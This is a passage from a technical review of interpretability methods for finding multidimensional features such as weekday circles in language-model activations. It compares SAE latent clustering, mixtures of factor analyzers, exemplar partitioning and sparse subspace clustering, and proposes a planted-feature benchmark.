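A circle in a plot might play no part in the model's computation. To test this, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, which is no better than guessing, even though it has circles for both weekdays and months.

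In the two larger models, they fitted a circle to the activations at the day or month token, using the top five principal components and the true labels. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. When they tried points at other radii and angles in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday on the circle.

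These interventions show that the models use the circles, but they relied on a plane fitted to labelled prompts. Only one experiment, on weekdays in Mistral, used the plane from the SAE clusters. It measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the answer that fits the new day, so a negative value means the intervention worked. At layer 8, the average was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the labelled plane. Applying the same planes at layer 6 gave −2.32 with the SAE plane and 0.03 with the labelled plane. The SAE plane may therefore be closer to the one the model uses across layers, although the evidence is from one concept in one model.

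### Simplices in Gemma-2-9B

Simplices, like rings, are worth looking for. Small transformers trained on sequences from a process with hidden states can represent their current probabilities for those states as a point in a simplex with one corner per state, such as a triangle for three states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text.

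Levinson applied K-subspaces to the 16,384 decoder directions of an SAE on layer 20, once with 512 clusters and once with 768. K-subspaces can group perpendicular directions that share a plane, which cosine similarity would separate. Levinson then rebuilt activations from each cluster alone and trained a network to write each resulting point as a weighted average of a few corners, with weights called barycentric coordinates. Thirteen clusters, each containing between 4 and 26 latents, passed the screening. Eleven had three corners and two had four.

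A simplex can appear even if the model never represents a blend of states. Suppose three latents respond to formal, casual and technical text, and only one is active at a time. The rebuilt points gather at three corners, and a triangle fits them well. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact: the latents cover different regions of one variable, and the best of them should predict the model's output as well as the full coordinates do. (By the definition of Engels and colleagues, such a cloud is a mixture and therefore reducible.)

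For each of 50 next-word tokens, Levinson fitted one linear model that predicts the token's log-probability from the barycentric coordinates, and others that each predict it from a single latent. A cluster passes the test if the coordinates predict significantly better than the best single latent across the 50 tokens. Five clusters passed, one only on points near the corners, two only on points in the interior, and two on both.

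For comparison, Levinson divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes as the real clusters. Three of these null clusters passed the screening, and none of the three passed the prediction test. (According to a caption in the paper, one did, but the values in the table show none.) But three is a very small control group. If real and null clusters were equally likely to pass the prediction test, all five passes among the 16 clusters would fall on real ones 29% of the time.

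The test also does not fully exclude tiling. If a token's log-probability is −1, −2 and −3 in three equally common kinds of text, the best single latent explains 75% of the variance, because it distinguishes only one kind from the other two. The coordinates explain all of it, even though no text blends the three kinds. Points in the interior give better evidence, but a cluster that lumps together two independent features could also pass the test there. Levinson raises a similar possibility for the 26-latent cluster with the most consistent advantage, which has no clear meaning. Its coordinates explained 24% of the variance in the interior, compared with 16% for the best latent. The separability index would help identify such clusters, since it is low for independent features.

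Levinson also pushed activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. Eight real clusters had corners clear enough for this test, and they scored from 0.118 to 0.419. The null clusters scored from 0.150 to 0.358, and only one real cluster scored higher than the best null cluster. That cluster has six latents and seems to concern grammatical person. It had passed the prediction test near the corners but failed it in the interior, and at each corner a single latent supplied at least 97% of the cluster's activity. One would expect this pattern from separate latents that activate one at a time.

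The full method did work on a small transformer trained on five known processes at once. With the best settings, it found a separate cluster for each process and explained an average of 61% of the variance in the hidden states, with a range of 31% to 89%.

### Density and co-occurrence

Density-based clustering algorithms such as HDBSCAN label latents in sparse regions as noise instead of forcing every latent into a group. In an informal experiment on GPT-2 Small, HDBSCAN grouped the latents for weekdays with one for "yesterday", and their decoder directions again formed a ring. Another cluster contained 17 latents for compass directions. But HDBSCAN could assign at most about 35% of the latents in any layer of GPT-2 Small to clusters, and it labelled more than 90% as noise in every layer of Gemma-2-2B.

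Another approach groups latents that are active together, ignoring their directions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) counted how often latents of Gemma-2-2B were active within the same block of 256 tokens, then applied spectral clustering to the counts. When they used two clusters, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English text. These clusters matched the geometry of the decoder directions far better than chance, but they are broad topics rather than features with a few dimensions.

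Counting co-activations within single tokens would be more specific, but it could miss the weekdays. A token is rarely both "Monday" and "Thursday", so latents on opposite sides of the ring would seldom be active together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), found that most latents are independent, but a small share form clusters whose members occur together more often than chance and map out interpretable subspaces. Clarke notes in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* that these clusters became smaller and rarer in wider SAEs. Engels and colleagues suggest linking two latents if either their directions or their activity is similar.

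Huang and Hahn tried latent clustering as a baseline for dividing the whole activation space of GPT-2 Small into orthogonal subspaces. The version with a similarity threshold produced a few very large clusters and many tiny ones. After they discarded clusters of three or fewer latents, none of the 16 settings gave a usable number of subspaces (between 5 and 50). Spectral clustering gave usable subspaces, but they scored lower on average than those from Huang and Hahn's own method. This is a hard test for a method meant to find a few small features, because the subspaces had to fill the whole space and each new one lost any part that overlapped with earlier ones.

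### What the dictionary separates and what it loses

The main argument for clustering latents is that the SAE has already split each activation into its parts, which subspace clustering cannot do. A few tens of thousands of decoder directions are far easier to cluster than billions of activations that are each a sum of several parts. This procedure found the weekday circle in Mistral without labels, and changing the circle changed the model's answers.

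However, the result depends on how the SAE divided the feature. For example, the SAE may cover a plane with just four latents, along $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Their pairwise cosines are 0 or −1, so no positive threshold links any of them. Sparse self-expression would link each direction only to its opposite, splitting the plane into two lines. K-subspaces could put all four in one cluster, but four directions among thousands are weak evidence for a plane.

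A larger dictionary may fill in the gaps around a ring, but it can also split latents by meaning. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe how a latent for mathematics may split into separate latents for algebra and geometry. A cluster of similar directions may then be a set of narrower topics rather than a multidimensional feature, so the shape of the reconstructed point cloud still has to be tested.

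Any part of a feature that the SAE fails to reconstruct is also missing from the cloud. If clustering has found the feature, one can check for this by projecting the original activations onto the feature's plane. Engels and colleagues did this for the weekdays, and the circle was still visible. This check isn't possible for a feature that the SAE has lost, because there is no plane to project onto.

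## Clustering raw language-model activations

Clustering raw activations keeps information that an SAE loses, but leaves the data in superposition. Most attempts so far divide activations into regions, which are groups of nearby points around a centre. A region may correspond to a word, a topic or a behaviour, but a method also has to find a subspace to describe a feature such as the circle formed by the days of the week.

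### Mixtures of factor analyzers at scale

In the largest test, Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of factor analyzers, which combine regions with subspaces, to two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components, each on 100 million activations from the Pile, a large collection of text. Every component has a centroid and ten loadings, so the largest mixture for Llama contains 352,000 vectors of 4,096 dimensions. Training has three steps:

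1. Run K-means on 4 million activations and use its centres as the starting centroids.
2. Start with equal probabilities for all components, random loadings, and a shared noise variance of 1 in every coordinate.
3. Adjust all the parameters by gradient descent to raise the likelihood of the activations.

Starting from randomly chosen activations took slightly fewer steps but gave a lower likelihood. Starting from random vectors often led to poor solutions, with the centroids close together.

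The trained mixture approximates an activation as

$$x \approx \sum_k R_k(x)\,(\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k),$$

with the responsibilities $R_k$, centroids $\mu_k$, loadings $W_k$ and factors $\hat z_k$ defined as before. When one component has nearly all the responsibility, this reduces to $\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k$, the centroid of one region plus an offset within its ten-dimensional subspace.

One region in Llama, for example, covers genres of film and fiction. Moving an activation towards the region's centroid promotes words such as "thriller" and "sitcom". Moving it along one loading promotes "fantasy" and "realms", and moving it along another promotes "detective" and "spy". These examples are only illustrative, because rotating the loadings would give an equally good model with different axes.

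### Broad regions, narrow regions and their neighbours

Some regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others are broad, such as one for genres. Shafran and colleagues had a language model label a sample of the regions. The labels seem reliable, since three human annotators agreed with the model on all 29 regions they checked. Larger mixtures had many more narrow regions in Gemma, but most regions in Llama stayed broad even with 32,000 components.

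One theme often covers several neighbouring components. For instance, separate components for happiness and surprise lie close together. For 670 components, a language model judged whether each of the three components with the nearest centroids shared the theme. At least one did for 61% of the components, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%. On average, 39% of the neighbours shared the theme, but Shafran and colleagues do not give the rate for randomly chosen pairs, so we cannot tell how much of this is due to closeness.

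The paper also reports no known circular feature. A mixture with thousands of components might well give each weekday its own narrow region. The weekday circle would then appear in the positions of the seven centroids, and no single component's subspace would contain it. One could test this by applying PCA to the centroids of each group of neighbouring components and looking for rings.

### Reconstruction error

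The low-dimensional subspaces do capture some structure. Shafran and colleagues measured the mean squared error per coordinate on 10 million activations from Wikipedia:

| Model and layer | SAE | K-means, 32,000 centres | Mixture, 1,000 components | Mixture, 32,000 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 |
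| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

A mixture with 1,000 components stores 11,000 centroids and loadings in total, but fits at least as well as K-means with 32,000 centroids. This is the paper's most direct evidence that activations within a region vary mainly along a few directions.

The largest mixture has lower error than the SAE at two of the four layers, although the paper states that SAEs have lower error in all settings. At layer 8 of Llama, the SAE's error is about three times that of K-means with only 1,000 centres (0.007). An error this large suggests a technical mismatch, such as activations scaled differently from those in the SAE's training. If so, the comparison at that layer is not informative.

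### The interpretable share

Shafran and colleagues report that interpretable parts account for 0.96 of the mixture's decomposition and 0.29 of the SAEs'. They took 50 activations for each method, added up the lengths of the interpretable parts and divided by the total length of all the parts. However, they used a different test of interpretability for each kind of part:

- A centroid counted if a written description of its region fitted the context.
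- For the offset, graduate students compared the activation with the ten activations in the region that had the most similar factors and the ten that had the least similar. The offset counted if the similar ones shared a concept with the activation that was weak or absent in the others.
- An SAE latent counted if a language model judged that the latent's description on Neuronpedia, a public database, was relevant to the token.

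A meaningful latent therefore fails if its description is poor, whereas the offset needs no description. The language model's judgments of latents also agreed only moderately well with people's (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The measure also favours coarse decompositions. A method that represented each activation by the average activation of its token would score 1 without using the context, because its only part would have a description such as "the word National", which always fits. The measure does not penalise what a decomposition leaves out. At layer 6 of Gemma, the 8,000-component mixture used in this test had an error of 0.896, about 50% above the SAE's.

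The gap between 0.96 and 0.29 is not good evidence that the mixture separates features better. A fairer comparison would apply the students' test to both methods, using activations with similar and dissimilar values on the SAE's latents.

### Locating variables in the model

The causal tests are more informative. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from a benchmark for finding where a model stores a variable. For each task, they replaced the chosen components' values in one prompt with those from another and checked whether the answer changed as it should. One task, RAVEL, covers facts such as a place's continent, country and language. The other is multiple-choice and tests whether a method can find the model's pointer to the position of the right answer.

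The table gives accuracies in percent. "Masking" learns which of the activation's original coordinates matter, and DAS (distributed alignment search) learns new directions. Both are supervised, and the other three methods also use labels to select components.

| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
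| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the SAE on every task, but Shafran and colleagues used new, smaller mixtures for this test, with 25 to 250 components, instead of the large ones. They fitted these to the benchmark's own training prompts and reported results for the best settings. This gives the mixtures an advantage over an SAE trained on general text.

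In an ablation with only the centroids available, the RAVEL scores for Gemma hardly changed (86, 64 and 59), but multiple-choice accuracy fell from 80% to 39%. A second ablation used a single factor analyzer, with one centroid and one subspace for all the data. It also matched the mixture on RAVEL but reached only 35% on multiple choice. The RAVEL results are therefore not evidence for a union of subspaces, because centroids alone or a single subspace is enough to produce them.

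Shafran and colleagues conclude from the multiple-choice results that this task needs subspaces that differ between regions. But the single factor analyzer may have failed because it had too few dimensions. Its rank was 25 or 50, the same as one component of the mixture, while the mixture had at least 2,500 loadings in total. PCA also uses the same directions for every activation, though presumably many more of them, and it reached 78% on Gemma and beat the mixture on Llama. Testing a single factor analyzer with several hundred factors would distinguish between the two explanations.

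### Steering with centroids

To steer the model towards a region, Shafran and colleagues replaced an activation $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$. To steer with an SAE latent, they added a multiple of its decoder direction to $x$. They generated continuations of the prompt "I think that" at about 15 steering strengths and had a language model rate how well each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was. For each centroid or latent, they kept the strength with the best combined score.

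On Gemma, centroids had roughly double the median score of SAE latents. On Llama, their median was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Centroids scored higher because the text expressed the concept more strongly, although it was slightly less fluent on average. Prompting the model with the concept's name worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

The size of the advantage depends on the measure and on the type of intervention. In a preliminary test with 100 centroids and 100 latents at layer 18 of Gemma, centroids scored 0.24 on average and latents 0.195, with standard deviations of about 0.2. When Shafran and colleagues added the centroids instead of moving towards them, the mean fell to 0.12. The steering test used only the regions, not the subspaces.

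### Exemplars and K-means

Simpler methods divide activations into regions without fitting subspaces. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Rumbelow subtracts the mean from each activation, scales it to unit length and compares it with a growing list of exemplars, which are observed activations. If the nearest exemplar is within a threshold, the activation joins that exemplar's region; otherwise it becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a batch of 16,384 activations adds no exemplars.

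The threshold is the $p$-th percentile of the distances between pairs of activations in a sample. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this gives about 203 regions for $p = 10$ and 5,129 for $p = 2$. Building the regions takes roughly a thousandth of the tokens needed to train a comparable SAE.

The main test uses 500 named concepts from the benchmark AxBench. For each concept, Rumbelow used labelled examples to choose a region, then measured how well closeness to the region's exemplar identified new examples. The mean AUC was 0.881. The best SAE latent, also chosen with labels, reached 0.911. A latent matched to the concept in advance reached 0.755, but this comparison is less equal because nobody searched for the best latent. A classifier that used only the words in the text reached 0.931, so a high score on this benchmark does not require finding the model's own features.

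An experiment on refusal has better controls. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, refusals gathered in one region. Removing the direction of that region's exemplar from the activations lowered the refusal rate by up to 96 percentage points, while removing the exemplar directions of other regions with similar size and tightness had no effect. But earlier work had found that a single direction controls refusal, so the experiment doesn't test multidimensional features.

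Rumbelow also claims that the regions retain almost all the information that linear probes can extract. Accuracy was 64.1% with 203 regions and 65.2% with the raw activations. However, this "top-1" score appears to use only the best single coordinate in each case. If so, it compares one region with one of 2,304 raw coordinates, which is a weak baseline.

The regions partly depend on the order of the data, because the first activation in a new area becomes its exemplar. Regions were ranked for reliability using a measure of their size and tightness. Across five data orders, the top 20% had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their best matches, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom 20%.

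Superposition limits what such regions can represent. If an activation is the sum of 20 perpendicular parts of equal length, its cosine with each part is only 0.22, so its nearest exemplar is likely to be an activation that shares several of those parts. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that being close to two exemplars does not split an activation into two features.

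Ordinary K-means also finds recognisable groups. An informal experiment on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct divided a million activations into 64 clusters, then split these repeatedly until there were 2,048. Some clusters contained verbs or place names, and several contained the word "in" in different contexts. Given 20 examples from one cluster and 20 from different clusters, a language model identified the coherent set about 97% of the time. In the same test with SAE latents instead of clusters, it succeeded 79% of the time.

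This comparison is biased in favour of the clusters because, with 64 clusters, each cluster's 20 examples were the most typical of about 161,000 candidates, while each SAE latent's 20 came from only about 39 and included many weak ones. Replacing an activation with a cluster's average direction also changed how the model continued the text, but the experiment shows only two cases and has no random controls. *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering* demonstrates looking up the nearest neighbours of individual activations in a small network for adding four-digit numbers, but reports no measurements.

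### Has anyone tried sparse self-expression?

No published work seems to have tested sparse self-expression on language-model activations. The closest test is on image classifiers, in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022). They took a random sample of the activations at each location in an image and used the elastic net to express each one as a combination of the others. They then removed outliers based on the size of their weights, applied spectral clustering and used PCA to find a basis for each cluster.

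On ImageNet photographs of basketball, this method separated shirts, heads, the ball, and the gym's floor and walls. Single PCA directions gave less coherent groups and did not pick out the ball. The evidence is mainly visual, and the setting suits the method because the user can restrict the data to one category and each activation describes one location, which often shows a single object. A language-model activation, by contrast, may combine a word, its grammatical role and the topic of the whole text.

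For a language model, consider $10^8$ activations of width 2,304, as in the Gemma mixtures. A dense coefficient matrix would have $10^{16}$ entries, or 40 petabytes at four bytes each. With 20 nonzero weights per point, it has only $2 \times 10^9$, which fit in about 16 gigabytes with their positions. Finding them by orthogonal matching pursuit takes 20 steps, each of which compares every point with every other:

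$$20 \times 2{,}304 \times (10^8)^2 \approx 4.6 \times 10^{20} \text{ multiply-adds}.$$

A processor that sustains $2 \times 10^{14}$ multiply-adds per second would need 27 days, and 64 such processors would need about ten hours. By comparison, computing the responsibilities in a 32,000-component mixture takes about $8 \times 10^{16}$ multiply-adds for one pass through the same data.

Spectral clustering would then need one eigenvector per cluster. For 1,000 clusters, the eigenvectors have $10^{11}$ entries, which take up 400 gigabytes. For 32,000 clusters, they take up 13 terabytes, so storage becomes a serious problem if the data contain many subspaces.

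A full run would therefore take a lot of computation but is possible, and smaller runs take little. With a million activations, the greedy search takes about four minutes on one such processor. If weekday names make up one token in 5,000, this sample would contain 200 of them, enough to look for a circle. Expressing each activation using only 100,000 exemplars would cut the computation for the full search to a thousandth.

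The mismatch between the model and the data is a bigger obstacle than computation, because more computing power would still leave too few points for each combination of active features. For example, Huang and Hahn found separate subspaces in GPT-2 Small that mainly encode the current token, the previous token, the position, and the topic. Every activation has a component in each of these subspaces, so no single cluster can describe it.

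The methods thus return quite different things:

| Method | What it finds | How it describes an activation |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, exemplars | Regions | One region |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Regions with a subspace in each | One region and an offset |
| Sparse self-expression | Subspaces | One subspace |
| Huang and Hahn's rotation | Orthogonal subspaces | A part in every subspace |

### Raw activations compared with latents

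Grouping SAE latents has so far recovered more known multidimensional features than clustering raw activations. Engels and colleagues found the circles for weekdays and months this way. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found that reconstructing a known shape took many more latents than the shape has dimensions, which they call dilution.

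Dilution makes it harder to find the right latents to group. Bhalla and colleagues tested five ways of linking latents, using the three main ones for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. The cosine between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not separate the three features. A model of which latents are active together did. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if not, it assumes

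$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big( \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i \Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct dependence between latents $i$ and $j$ after controlling for all the others. Latents for different weekdays would have a strongly negative $J_{ij}$, so grouping latents by the absolute value of $J_{ij}$ can find them, while simple counts of joint activity could miss them.

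This comparison used only nine latents, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking. When applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a previously unknown one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such grouping unreliable, because some latents respond to several features.

On the other criteria, the two approaches are closer:

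| Criterion | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Known features recovered | Words, topics and refusal, but no known circle | Weekdays, months, years, colours and temperature |
| Null controls | Matched exemplars for refusal, none for the mixtures' themes | Random groups of latents in Levinson's test, but very few |
| Causal effect | Steering with centroids, removing the refusal exemplar | Changing the weekday in a plane found from latents |
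| Stability across runs | Measured for exemplars, not for mixtures | Individual latents vary, and the stability of groups is largely unknown |

Neither approach has adequate controls. Levinson used only a few random groups of latents as controls, and Shafran and colleagues did not compare their regions with random ones of equal size. Shafran and colleagues also compared different starting points only by the fit and the spread of the centroids, and did not check whether two runs find the same regions.

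Bhalla and colleagues point out that differences between SAE runs may only reflect equally good ways of covering the same shape. The subspace spanned by a group of latents might therefore be stable even if no individual latent is. This would be easy to check by training several SAEs on the same data and measuring the principal angles between the spans of matching groups.

### An experiment with planted features

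A direct comparison needs data for which the true features are known. Bhalla and colleagues built a synthetic set of this kind, with 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of points from a few of the shapes. They used it to study SAEs, but one could run raw clustering on the same data. To keep the complexity of real text, one could also plant features in real activations:

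1. Take activations from Gemma-2-2B, subtract their mean and scale them to unit length. Choose 100 random planes. For each plane, add a vector of length $r$ at a random angle to a random share $q$ of the activations, so that each activation contains $100q$ planted rings on average.
2. In 100 other planes, plant decoys that are not irreducible, such as two independent one-dimensional features with the same frequency and average squared length as a ring.
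3. Give the same activations to sparse self-expression, a mixture of factor analyzers, and an SAE whose latents are then grouped by direction or by joint activity. Allow each method the same number of candidate subspaces, with at most four dimensions each.
4. For every planted plane, find the candidate with the highest affinity to it and test how accurately its coordinates predict the angle in new activations. Repeat the matching for 100 random planes with nothing planted in them, to see how good a match arises by chance.
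5. Apply the separability and mixture indices to the candidates, and count how many decoys pass as irreducible.
6. Repeat everything with five random seeds and count the rings that a method finds every time.

The results should depend mainly on $r$ and $q$. With $r = 2$ and one ring active, the ring accounts for 80% of the activation's squared length, so raw clustering has a good chance of working. With $r = 0.3$ and 20 rings active, each ring accounts for only about 3%. Sharing a ring and an angle then adds 0.09 to the inner product of two activations, and shared words or topics could easily add more. If self-expression still recovers rings in that setting and grouped latents do not, superposition is a smaller obstacle to raw clustering than the counting argument implies.

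The mixture should be tested again with several of its subspaces combined for each activation, which greatly improved its recovery in Fel and colleagues' synthetic test. A similar improvement here would mean that clustering raw activations can find the right subspaces, even though assigning each activation to only one of them is wrong.

Planted rings play no part in the model's computation, so they cannot be used to test causal effects. To test those, one could run the same methods on Mistral 7B's unmodified activations and look for the weekday and month circles. If a method finds one, moving an activation around it should change the model's answers to calendar questions, while the same change in a random plane should not.
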